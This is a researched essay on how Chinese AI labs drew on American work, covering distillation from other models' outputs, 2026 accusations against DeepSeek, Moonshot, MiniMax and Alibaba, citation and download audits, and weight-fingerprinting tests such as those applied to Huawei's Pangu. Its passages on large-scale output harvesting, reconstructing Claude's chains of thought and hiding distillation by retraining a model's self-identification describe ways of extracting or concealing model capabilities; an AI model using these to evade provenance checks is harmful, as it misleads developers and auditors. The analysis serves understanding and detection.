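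R1 roughly matched the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024 on math and bug fixing, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed o1 on a test of graduate-level science, 71.5% to 75.7%. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

DeepSeek already had a reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which it had published in February 2024 along with a small mathematics model trained with it. On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, it released a preview of R1 that solved 52.5% of the AIME problems, compared with o1-preview's 44.6%. Ten weeks is very little time to build a reinforcement learning system from nothing, so DeepSeek was most likely already working on something similar when OpenAI announced o1-preview.

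Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. It scored 77.5% on AIME, also without process reward models or tree search. Two companies arrived at similar recipes at the same time, which suggests that any lab with a strong base model could do the same once it knew the approach worked. Quick replication also happens outside China and in other areas of AI. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

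### How to train on another model's answers

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers named in 2015, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's probabilities. For each next token, training reduces the loss

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. A company that sells access to a closed model usually provides its text but not its full list of probabilities. Outsiders therefore use a simpler loss,

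$$-\log p_S(v^*)$$

where $v^*$ is the token the teacher actually wrote. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call this distillation, but nearly everyone does.

Suppose a teacher model would continue "The bridge closed because of" with "ice" 60% of the time, "wind" 30% and "repairs" 10%. A student model trained on these probabilities gets all three figures from one example, while one trained on the teacher's text gets only one of the three words. Over many sampled answers, the average loss on the text approaches the loss on the probabilities, so training on text also works but takes more examples.

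Stanford's Alpaca, released on 13 March 2023, made the method famous. The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, then had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write more instructions in the same style and answer them, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, in three hours on eight NVIDIA chips, for less than $100. In a small blind comparison, five team members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

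Stanford published the examples and the code for research use only, because OpenAI's terms barred people from using its outputs to develop competing models. Chinese groups, including the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team, built on the work within weeks.

Researchers at Berkeley and several other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website, rather than paying for answers. The conversations contained real requests, often with several rounds of questions. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost about $300. The team asked GPT-4 to score the answers and reported that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

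Another Berkeley group soon showed that such results were partly misleading. They fine-tuned several models on ChatGPT's answers, and people rated about 70% of the new models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

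Chains of thought were much better teaching material. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that included R1's chains of thought, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 72.6% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead ran reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model of the same size, that model scored 47%. For a small model, training on a strong model's output worked better than reinforcement learning and took much less computing power.

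Distillation works less well on smaller models. Epoch AI lists scores of 55.5% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same examples, and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion. It also warns that a distilled model can do well on a few benchmarks but worse in general.

### Did R1 learn from o1's answers?

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. It did not publish the evidence, so this remains an accusation.

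DeepSeek replied in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published that September. It said it had not deliberately trained the base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. It also reported that the R1-Zero method worked on a small Qwen model that can't have learned from o1's answers because it came out before o1.

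R1-Zero is the strongest argument that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs. Its reinforcement learning used no examples of reasoning, and o1 hid its chains of thought anyway. Berkeley's TinyZero reproduced R1-Zero's result on a small scale within days of R1's release. The evidence is weaker for R1 itself, whose training began with a few thousand readable examples. DeepSeek got some of these by prompting models for detailed answers, and its paper did not say which models. The examples could have improved R1's style and early progress, but they can't account for the rise in R1-Zero's scores, because R1-Zero was trained without them.

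It was possible to copy from o1. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They further trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these examples and reported that it outscored o1-preview on AIME. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

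### The evidence from 2026

American accusations became much more specific in 2026. Anthropic made the first large one in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Reuters also reviewed papers and other records in which Chinese researchers described their use of American models. It reported first on military research, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and then on the wider practice in November.

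| Date in 2026 | Source | Kind of evidence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Accusation | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude: about 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax |
| April | Epoch AI | Finding (a rough estimate) | Distillation can probably make up for part of a tenfold shortage of computing |
| June | Anthropic's letter | Accusation | 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba |
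| August | Reuters | Documents | More than 80 papers and patents, mostly from military-linked institutions |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Accusation | Six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai |
| November | Reuters | Documents | More than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government records |

Anthropic described what each company had asked Claude for. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use, and redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot sent requests about coding, data analysis, vision and computer control, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's chains of thought. DeepSeek asked for reasoning and for harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions. It also used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers against written criteria much as an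 AI rater does in Anthropic's own constitutional AI.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. Nathan Lambert thought that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At the same rate, Moonshot would have collected 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek a little over one billion. Distilling R1 into smaller models took only about four billion, so MiniMax and Moonshot would have had more than enough for a serious effort. DeepSeek's total looks more like an experiment or a supplement, unless it used other American models much more heavily.

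These totals have other weaknesses. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher American response, cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. Also, an exchange with Claude isn't always distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and improve its own software. That breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions but doesn't put Claude's answers into a model's training data.

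The agencies' advisory makes the boldest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. Its section on DeepSeek supports this only weakly. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. According to Epoch AI's data, at least eight of the 12 came out after R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came out on 29 September 2025, eight months after R1 and well after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but then the list can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1. Most of the skills they list, such as legal work, coaching and creative writing, also have little to do with the mathematics and code that made R1 famous.

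The section on Moonshot is more plausible but also has problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence allows anyone to train on its answers. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and analysts were discussing Kimi K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but Moonshot must have done nearly all of K3's pretraining before Fable 5 came out.

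Researchers' descriptions of their own work are better evidence than accusations. In April 2025, an Alibaba team described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a small model to write such plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

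The military papers describe a similar method. Researchers in one intelligence and cyberwarfare unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks, AsiaOne reports.

Most of these projects trained small or specialised models. Unlike the accusations alone, they show that the practice is common in China, but they do not show how much it contributed to flagship models such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

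### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. China's government accused Washington of pursuing AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies had done similar things. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

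Alibaba did not respond to several news organisations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading labs use it on their own models. It objects to unauthorised use, and both it and OpenAI restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs. Distillation itself is not illegal. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that some Western commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. They pointed out that others had accused it of overreaching in its own data collection, for example by scraping Reddit. In September 2025, Anthropic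 had also settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic says.

### How much does distillation explain?

One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

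The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation can't supply a base model, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all report pretraining their own. Distillation also does little to explain innovations such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, which no American model had used before. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and notes that benchmark scores alone can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

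But distillation may still have mattered, especially in agentic coding. Good examples of long programming tasks are expensive to produce, but American models can write them by the million. The short lags of 2026 fit with heavy copying, because a company that can redirect its requests within a day could plausibly collect answers and fine-tune a model within two months. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps Chinese labs catch up more than imitating published ideas does, since American labs can read Chinese papers too.

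tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list other American contributions besides distillation, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and researchers who return from the United States. They single out distillation because they think it is both influential and relatively easy to stop. American labs could do so most simply by keeping their strongest models private. Chinese labs would then have no answers to train on, and if the gap grew much wider, that would be better evidence of their dependence than any count of exchanges.

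## How can a model's origins be measured?

Researchers can often prove that one public model descends from another's weights. They can trace borrowed methods only through what developers choose to cite, and they can hardly trace training on another model's answers at all. In an audit of Alibaba's 2023 Qwen report, OpenAI and universities were the largest suppliers, but the ranking depends on a few debatable decisions about credit. Microsoft, NVIDIA and other American companies now also build on the weights of Chinese models.

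### Counting citations

A researcher can count citations by listing the published work that a developer says it used and crediting the authors' employers. This method works well for the first Qwen report because Bai and colleagues name a source for almost every component.

Someone has to read the sentence around each citation, though. Bai and colleagues cite DPO, Stanford's simpler alternative to RLHF, but only in a survey of other people's work. A program that counted every entry in the reference list would credit Stanford for a method that Alibaba didn't report using. Larger counts have the same problem. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Qwen appears in 22.0% of research papers that use a single family of models and, in 2026, in 62.1% of those that use several. The second figure is weak evidence of reliance, because such papers often include a model only for comparison.

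Developers also cite the wrong paper. For RMSNorm, Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on a later variant, not the 2019 paper from Edinburgh and Zurich that introduced it. For preference pretraining, they cite Anthropic's second paper on the subject instead of its first, which doesn't change the totals because both came from Anthropic. Omissions are harder to correct. For example, someone counting citations in 01.AI's first announcements would have found no sign that its work drew on Llama.

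### What Qwen's ingredients came from

The table lists 16 main ingredients of the first Qwen models and credits each to whoever published it first, even where Alibaba cited a later paper.

| Ingredient | First publisher | Kind of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | Architecture |
| Next-token pretraining | OpenAI | Recipe |
| LLaMA's layout | Meta | Architecture |
| SwiGLU | Google | Architecture |
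| Rotary embedding | Zhuiyi Technology | Architecture |
| RMSNorm | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | Architecture |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Software |
| AdamW | University of Freiburg | Recipe |
| cl100k vocabulary | OpenAI | Software |
| ChatML | OpenAI | Recipe |
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | Recipe |
| PPO | OpenAI | Recipe |
| Preference pretraining | Anthropic | Recipe |
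| NTK-aware scaling | bloc97, a Reddit user | Recipe |
| ReAct | Princeton and Google | Recipe |
| Self-instruct | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI and others | Recipe |

AdamW is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. NTK-aware scaling extends the rotary position method so a model can handle longer texts than it was trained on. ReAct is a format in which a model alternates between written reasoning and requests to outside tools. Self-instruct is a method in which a model writes its own training examples from a few samples. Alibaba used it to make about 2,000 examples of tool use.

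None of the 16 ingredients is a set of weights. The next table adds them up in three ways. The first column gives one point per ingredient and assigns joint papers to the lead author's employer. The second splits the points for RLHF and ReAct between their two suppliers. The third also counts more important ingredients more heavily. The Transformer and next-token pretraining count five times as much as an ingredient with ready substitutes, and LLaMA's layout, RLHF, FlashAttention and AdamW count three times as much. This column is scaled to add up to 16 as well.

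| Supplier | One point each | Joint papers split | Split and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Universities and non-profits | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Google | 2 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Zhuiyi Technology | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bloc97 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together get six points in every column, but that result depends more on who gets credit for next-token pretraining than on the choice of column. Bai and colleagues cite OpenAI's first GPT paper for the method, but researchers had already trained neural networks to predict the next word for years, and two at Google had used this to pretrain a recurrent network in 2015. If Google gets the credit, its weighted score rises to 5.75 and OpenAI's falls to 2.25, which lowers the total for the three safety-motivated labs from six to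 3.5.

The shares also differ between the base model and the chatbot. Safety-motivated labs supplied two of the nine pretraining ingredients, next-token pretraining and the vocabulary, and four of the six used to turn the base model into an assistant, counting RLHF. Weighting by computing used would favour Google, Meta and the universities, because pretraining uses nearly all of it, while weighting by what a user of the chatbot would notice would favour OpenAI.

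Ranking borrowed work by its measured effect can also give odd results. On texts of 16,384 tokens, eight times the training length, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had a perplexity of 2,645, equivalent to choosing each next token from 2,645 equally likely options. A version of NTK-aware scaling, a technique from a Reddit post, cut this to 5.7 without further training. By that measure, the post was one of the most valuable things Alibaba borrowed, but the technique made no difference to short conversations.

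The audit's biggest weakness is that it counts citations, so Alibaba gets no credit for work it did itself. That work included collecting and cleaning as many as three trillion tokens of text, which was probably the most influential part of the project.

### Reading the labels on Hugging Face

When someone uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, they can add a tag naming the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these tags to measure which models other developers build on. The report comes from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models.

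Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 leading language models. They count a new model as a derivative if its tag lists one of these as its parent and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies merely converted to run on home computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese developers together had 70%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

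The tags are voluntary, and nobody checks them. Spam also got through the filter and caused most of an apparent jump for Qwen in June 2024. A tag names only the nearest parent, so if a programmer fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the tag names DeepSeek, although the weights came from Meta. In some analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) follows the chain back and credits the original developer.

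Downloads are a rougher measure of the same influence. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. Their figures include every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds one. Repeat requests raise the counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

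Longpre and colleagues, from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, had access to more precise records. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their main rankings included only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. For example, the serving program vLLM downloads a tiny Meta model from 2022 whenever it runs certain automatic tests.

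| Share of downloads | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| All models since June 2020 | 6.3% | 27.5% |

Both countries' shares look small because individuals and international online groups, many of which repackage other people's models, account for most of the rest. The LM Studio community, one of these groups, had 16.4% of downloads of the newer models, and a copy of Qwen downloaded from its page counts as international, not Chinese. China does much better in Lambert and Brand's totals, with 1.15 billion downloads to America's 723 million by March 2026. Lambert and Brand count only language models, while Longpre and colleagues include image generators, speech models and the old text classifiers that American companies dominated. Lambert and Brand's data also runs seven months later.

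Neither count shows how much people use a model. Qwen leads in downloads mainly because people download its small models so often. China also leads in traffic on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models. In January 2026, Chinese models received about 73% of the traffic to leading open models there, with DeepSeek at 31% and the phone maker Xiaomi at 27%.

### Did Huawei build Pangu from Qwen?

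Labels don't help when a developer denies that it built its model on another one. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of having "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a case it argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). In upcycling, a developer copies a dense model's feed-forward networks to make the experts of a larger model, then trains the result further.

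HonestAGI's test is simple. Each layer of a Transformer has four attention matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. For each matrix $M$ in layer $l$, the test calculates the standard deviation of all its numbers, $\sigma_l=\text{std}(M_l)$. This gives one list per type of matrix, with one entry per layer. The test then measures how closely the two models' lists rise and fall together:

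$$\rho=\text{corr}(\sigma^A,\sigma^B)$$

Suppose the query matrices in a four-layer model have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, and those in another model have 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04. The correlation between the two sets is 0.91. If the second model's figures were exactly double the first's, the correlation would be 1, so multiplying all the weights by the same factor wouldn't hide copying from this test.

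For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, averaging 0.927. Yoon and colleagues found that most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also tried the test on known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own dense models, and found very similar patterns.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost that Huawei's published code still contained a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The lab said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards,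 according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show whether Huawei also reused the weights. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

The correlation is suspicious, but it is not proof. The test reduces a query matrix of 26 million numbers to a single number, and in the example above, the two models need not have any weights in common. If the spread of the weights tends to grow with depth in both models, the correlation can be strong even when the models are unrelated.

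Later researchers disagree about how well the test works. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that it was right 99.6% of the time on a standard set of models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried it on more than 110 pairs of models. Models with the same base scored high, as they should, but scores for unrelated models overlapped with scores for models of different sizes in the same series. The overlap matters less for Pangu, because HonestAGI alleged that Huawei's model shares a base with Qwen, not that it belongs to the Qwen series.

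Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that adds up the squares of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. Because these weights usually average about zero, the new measure is nearly the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, and the correlations barely change. Its better results probably come from also including the feed-forward matrices.

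Even an accurate test produces false alarms over many comparisons. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking one model against the 1,500 that Lambert and Brand track would wrongly flag about 15. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such false matches, and models merged from several parents, as problems that still need more study.

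### A stronger test of shared weights

Zhang and Goldstein's own method compares individual columns of the weights. Each position in a token's vector has a role, but which position gets which role depends on the model's random starting weights. Reordering the positions throughout the network wouldn't change how it works. The order in two separately trained models would therefore match only by chance, while a descendant normally keeps its parent's order.

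The method takes the tokens that two models have in common and finds the pairing of positions that best lines up their token tables. A score $c$ measures the quality of the match and equals the number of positions, $n$, for identical tables. The probability that unrelated models would match this well is at most about

$$p\approx n!\;e^{-c^2/2}$$

where $n!$ is the number of possible pairings. To test it, Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model with 896 positions, replaced its tokenizer, erased its token table and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The new table scored 325.9 against the old one. The number of pairings is about $10^{2258}$ and the exponential is about $10^{-23063}$, so the probability of a coincidence is around $10^{-20805}$. Early in the retraining, when the score was only 94.5, the test found nothing.

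The method made no mistakes on the standard set. It also found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which supports Moonshot's account that it borrowed DeepSeek's design and trained its own weights. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 further models, including Huawei's Pangu, whose origin they classed as unclear. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Huawei copied Qwen.

Comparing models only by the distance between their weights can hide a real relationship or suggest a false one. Long training can move a model's weights far from those it started with. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, yet *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama diverges more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models of the same design do from each other.

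All these tests also miss distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent under the definition in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, even if it learned everything from another model's answers.

### Testing what a model says

The simplest way to look for distillation is to ask a model what it is. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often said it was ChatGPT. This probably means that its training data included text written by ChatGPT, but DeepSeek could have collected that text from the web by accident. A careful developer can also hide distillation from this test by using a small number of training examples to teach the model to give the right name.

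A better test uses questions that very few models can answer. In 2024, MiniCPM's Chinese developers suspected that Llama3-V, built by Stanford students, was a copy of their model. They had trained MiniCPM to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, and Llama3-V could read them too. The students apologised and withdrew their model. The version of MiniCPM they had copied was a Chinese adaptation of American weights, Meta's Llama 3.

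Researchers judge such tests by their true and false positive rates, which *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines using models of known origin. If a test flags 95 of 100 real descendants and 3 of 300 unrelated models, its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. Zhang and Goldstein point out that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended requests, so a test that used everyday questions would have a high false positive rate.

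### American models with Chinese weights

Several American companies say openly that they started from Chinese weights.

| American model | Developer | Starting weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | DeepSeek-R1 | Answering questions that China censors |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | DeepSeek-R1 | Fewer refusals and better safety |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | Hugging Face | Qwen2.5 | Mathematics |
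| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | NVIDIA | Qwen2.5 | Mathematics, science and code |
| Fara-7B | Microsoft | Qwen2.5-VL | Operating a web browser |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Programming |

NVIDIA made OpenReasoning-Nemotron by fine-tuning Alibaba's weights on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models in the table are fairly small or experimental. Composer 2 matters more commercially because Cursor sells it to programmers as part of its main product. Cursor said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the model, and its own training for the rest. Cursor therefore contributed much more than a typical fine-tune does, but it still avoided pretraining a very large model.

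Chinese developers turned to Llama in 2023, when they had few good base models of their own. By contrast, the American labs with the strongest models keep them closed and don't need Chinese weights. American companies without a frontier model have more to gain from them, because the best open weights are now usually Chinese.

### What the methods miss

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't say that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. It acknowledged this after a user noticed Kimi's model name in the software's traffic. None of the four methods would have revealed the connection, because Cursor published no citation, tag or weights. A Chinese company that obtained an American base model could hide it in the same way by keeping its own model closed. Open weights are much easier to check, so the evidence is best for the companies that publish most.

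Researchers also take expertise with them when they move. Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with Google researchers on improved versions of the Transformer. Citations can record the papers he co-wrote there, but not what he learned about which experiments fail or how much time that knowledge saved Moonshot.

A count also can't show what would have happened if a supplier had published nothing. The unweighted audit gives RMSNorm and the Transformer one point each. Without RMSNorm, Alibaba could have used the older normalisation method and trained a little more slowly, but replacing the Transformer would have required a different kind of network, and how long the field would have taken to find a good one is a matter of judgement.

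## Would others have supplied what the safety-motivated labs did?

Other labs would probably have supplied most of what OpenAI and DeepMind did within about a year and a half. Google matched CLIP within weeks, while a substitute for GPT-3 might have taken from six months to more than a year. The delay is hardest to estimate for RLHF, whose inventors and critics disagree about whether it sped up the AI race.

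A lab can deserve credit for publishing a method first without having made much difference to when others got it. If one lab publishes a method in January and another, which was already working on the same idea, publishes it in March, the first lab gave everyone else the method only two months sooner. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) calls this multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same result independently, probably in part because they draw on the same earlier work.

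A later imitation is much weaker evidence that others would have supplied the same thing. Meta's OPT doesn't show that Meta would have come up with GPT-3, because Meta built OPT to copy it. A DeepMind model might have replaced an OpenAI one, but DeepMind is also counted as safety-motivated, so its models can't show what would have happened without any such lab. The table therefore lists substitutes from organisations outside that group. The delays it gives are rough judgements.

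| Contribution | Nearest substitute | What the substitute lacked | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's method, January 2021 | Google's ALIGN, February 2021 | Very little | Weeks |
| CLIP's weights, from January 2021 | LAION's reproductions, 2022 | Independence from CLIP | A year or more |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG, February 2020 | Nine tenths of the size | Six months to over a year |
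| OpenAI's scaling laws, January 2020 | A university study, September 2019 | Large Transformers | Some months |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 | Google's T5, October 2019 | A tested rule | About a year |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | Google's FLAN, September 2021, and LaMDA, January 2022 | Reinforcement learning | Months for a good chatbot, longer for RLHF |

### CLIP had a twin

Google's ALIGN used essentially the same training method as CLIP. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang et al., 2021) reported that ALIGN reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet without using its labelled photos, compared with 76.2% for CLIP. On one test of finding the photo that matches a caption, ALIGN ranked the right photo first 75.7% of the time, and CLIP 68.7%.

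Google's paper appeared about five weeks after OpenAI announced CLIP and already included comparisons with it. Jia and colleagues collected 1.8 billion image-text pairs and trained on 1,024 chip cores for 1.2 million steps. They can't have done all of that in five weeks, so they almost certainly started before they knew of CLIP. Both teams also had the same predecessors. OpenAI described CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a Stanford method for medical images, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* names scale as the crucial difference from such earlier work, which had used one or two hundred thousand images.

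In China, researchers at Renmin University published a model with separate image and text encoders in March 2021, trained on 30 million Chinese image-text pairs. They knew about CLIP by then, but they too must have collected much of their data before CLIP came out.

Google did not release ALIGN's weights, however, so a Chinese lab would have had to wait for LAION's models. LAION used CLIP to filter its training data, but it could probably have managed without that filter. Jia and colleagues cleaned ALIGN's data with simple rules, such as discarding any text that appeared with more than ten images, and made up for the noise by using more than four times as many pairs as OpenAI. LAION's models were already available when Alibaba released Chinese CLIP in late 2022, so Alibaba would have lost little time.

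### How early was GPT-3?

Rethink Priorities' estimate of six months for the delay without GPT-3 depends on a few pieces of thin evidence. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, first asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three answers:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's publication.
- Leading models often used ten times as much compute as the trend, and with that allowance the date was July 2020, two months after.
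- A researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large models about a year early.

Cottier gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

$$0.3\times25+0.5\times2+0.2\times12\approx 11\text{ months}$$

The first answer makes up more than two thirds of the total, but Cottier thought it was probably too late because it predicts an average model rather than the most expensive one. The other two answers average about five months.

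GPT-3 could have arrived 11 months early without speeding up other labs by the same amount. The best evidence of its effect on them comes from Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months.

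Other labs gain little from a secret model, though. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3, and Cottier thinks it held the paper back for about nine of those months. A Chinese lab that learned only from publications could have waited much longer than six months. China also seems to have paid close attention to GPT-3. In the search data Cottier examined, GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches in China than anywhere else, about nine times its share in the US. The data probably came from Google, which is blocked in mainland China, so they may reflect an unusual minority of people there.

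Any estimate of when others would have reached GPT-3's size without any safety-motivated lab has to start from the models they were building. NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by September 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020. If size had kept doubling every five months, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in mid-2021, about a year after OpenAI did. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the estimate may be optimistic because NVIDIA's model was based on OpenAI's GPT-2.

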